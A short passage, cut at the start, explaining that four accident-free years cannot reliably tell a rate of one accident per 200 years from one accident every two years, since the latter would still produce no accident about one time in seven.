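or one in 200 years. With 2,000 fallbacks in the same period, the estimate would be one accident every two years. Four years without an accident would be unsurprising in the first case and would happen about one time in seven in the second, so an outsider who knows only that there was no accident cannot confidently tell them apart.
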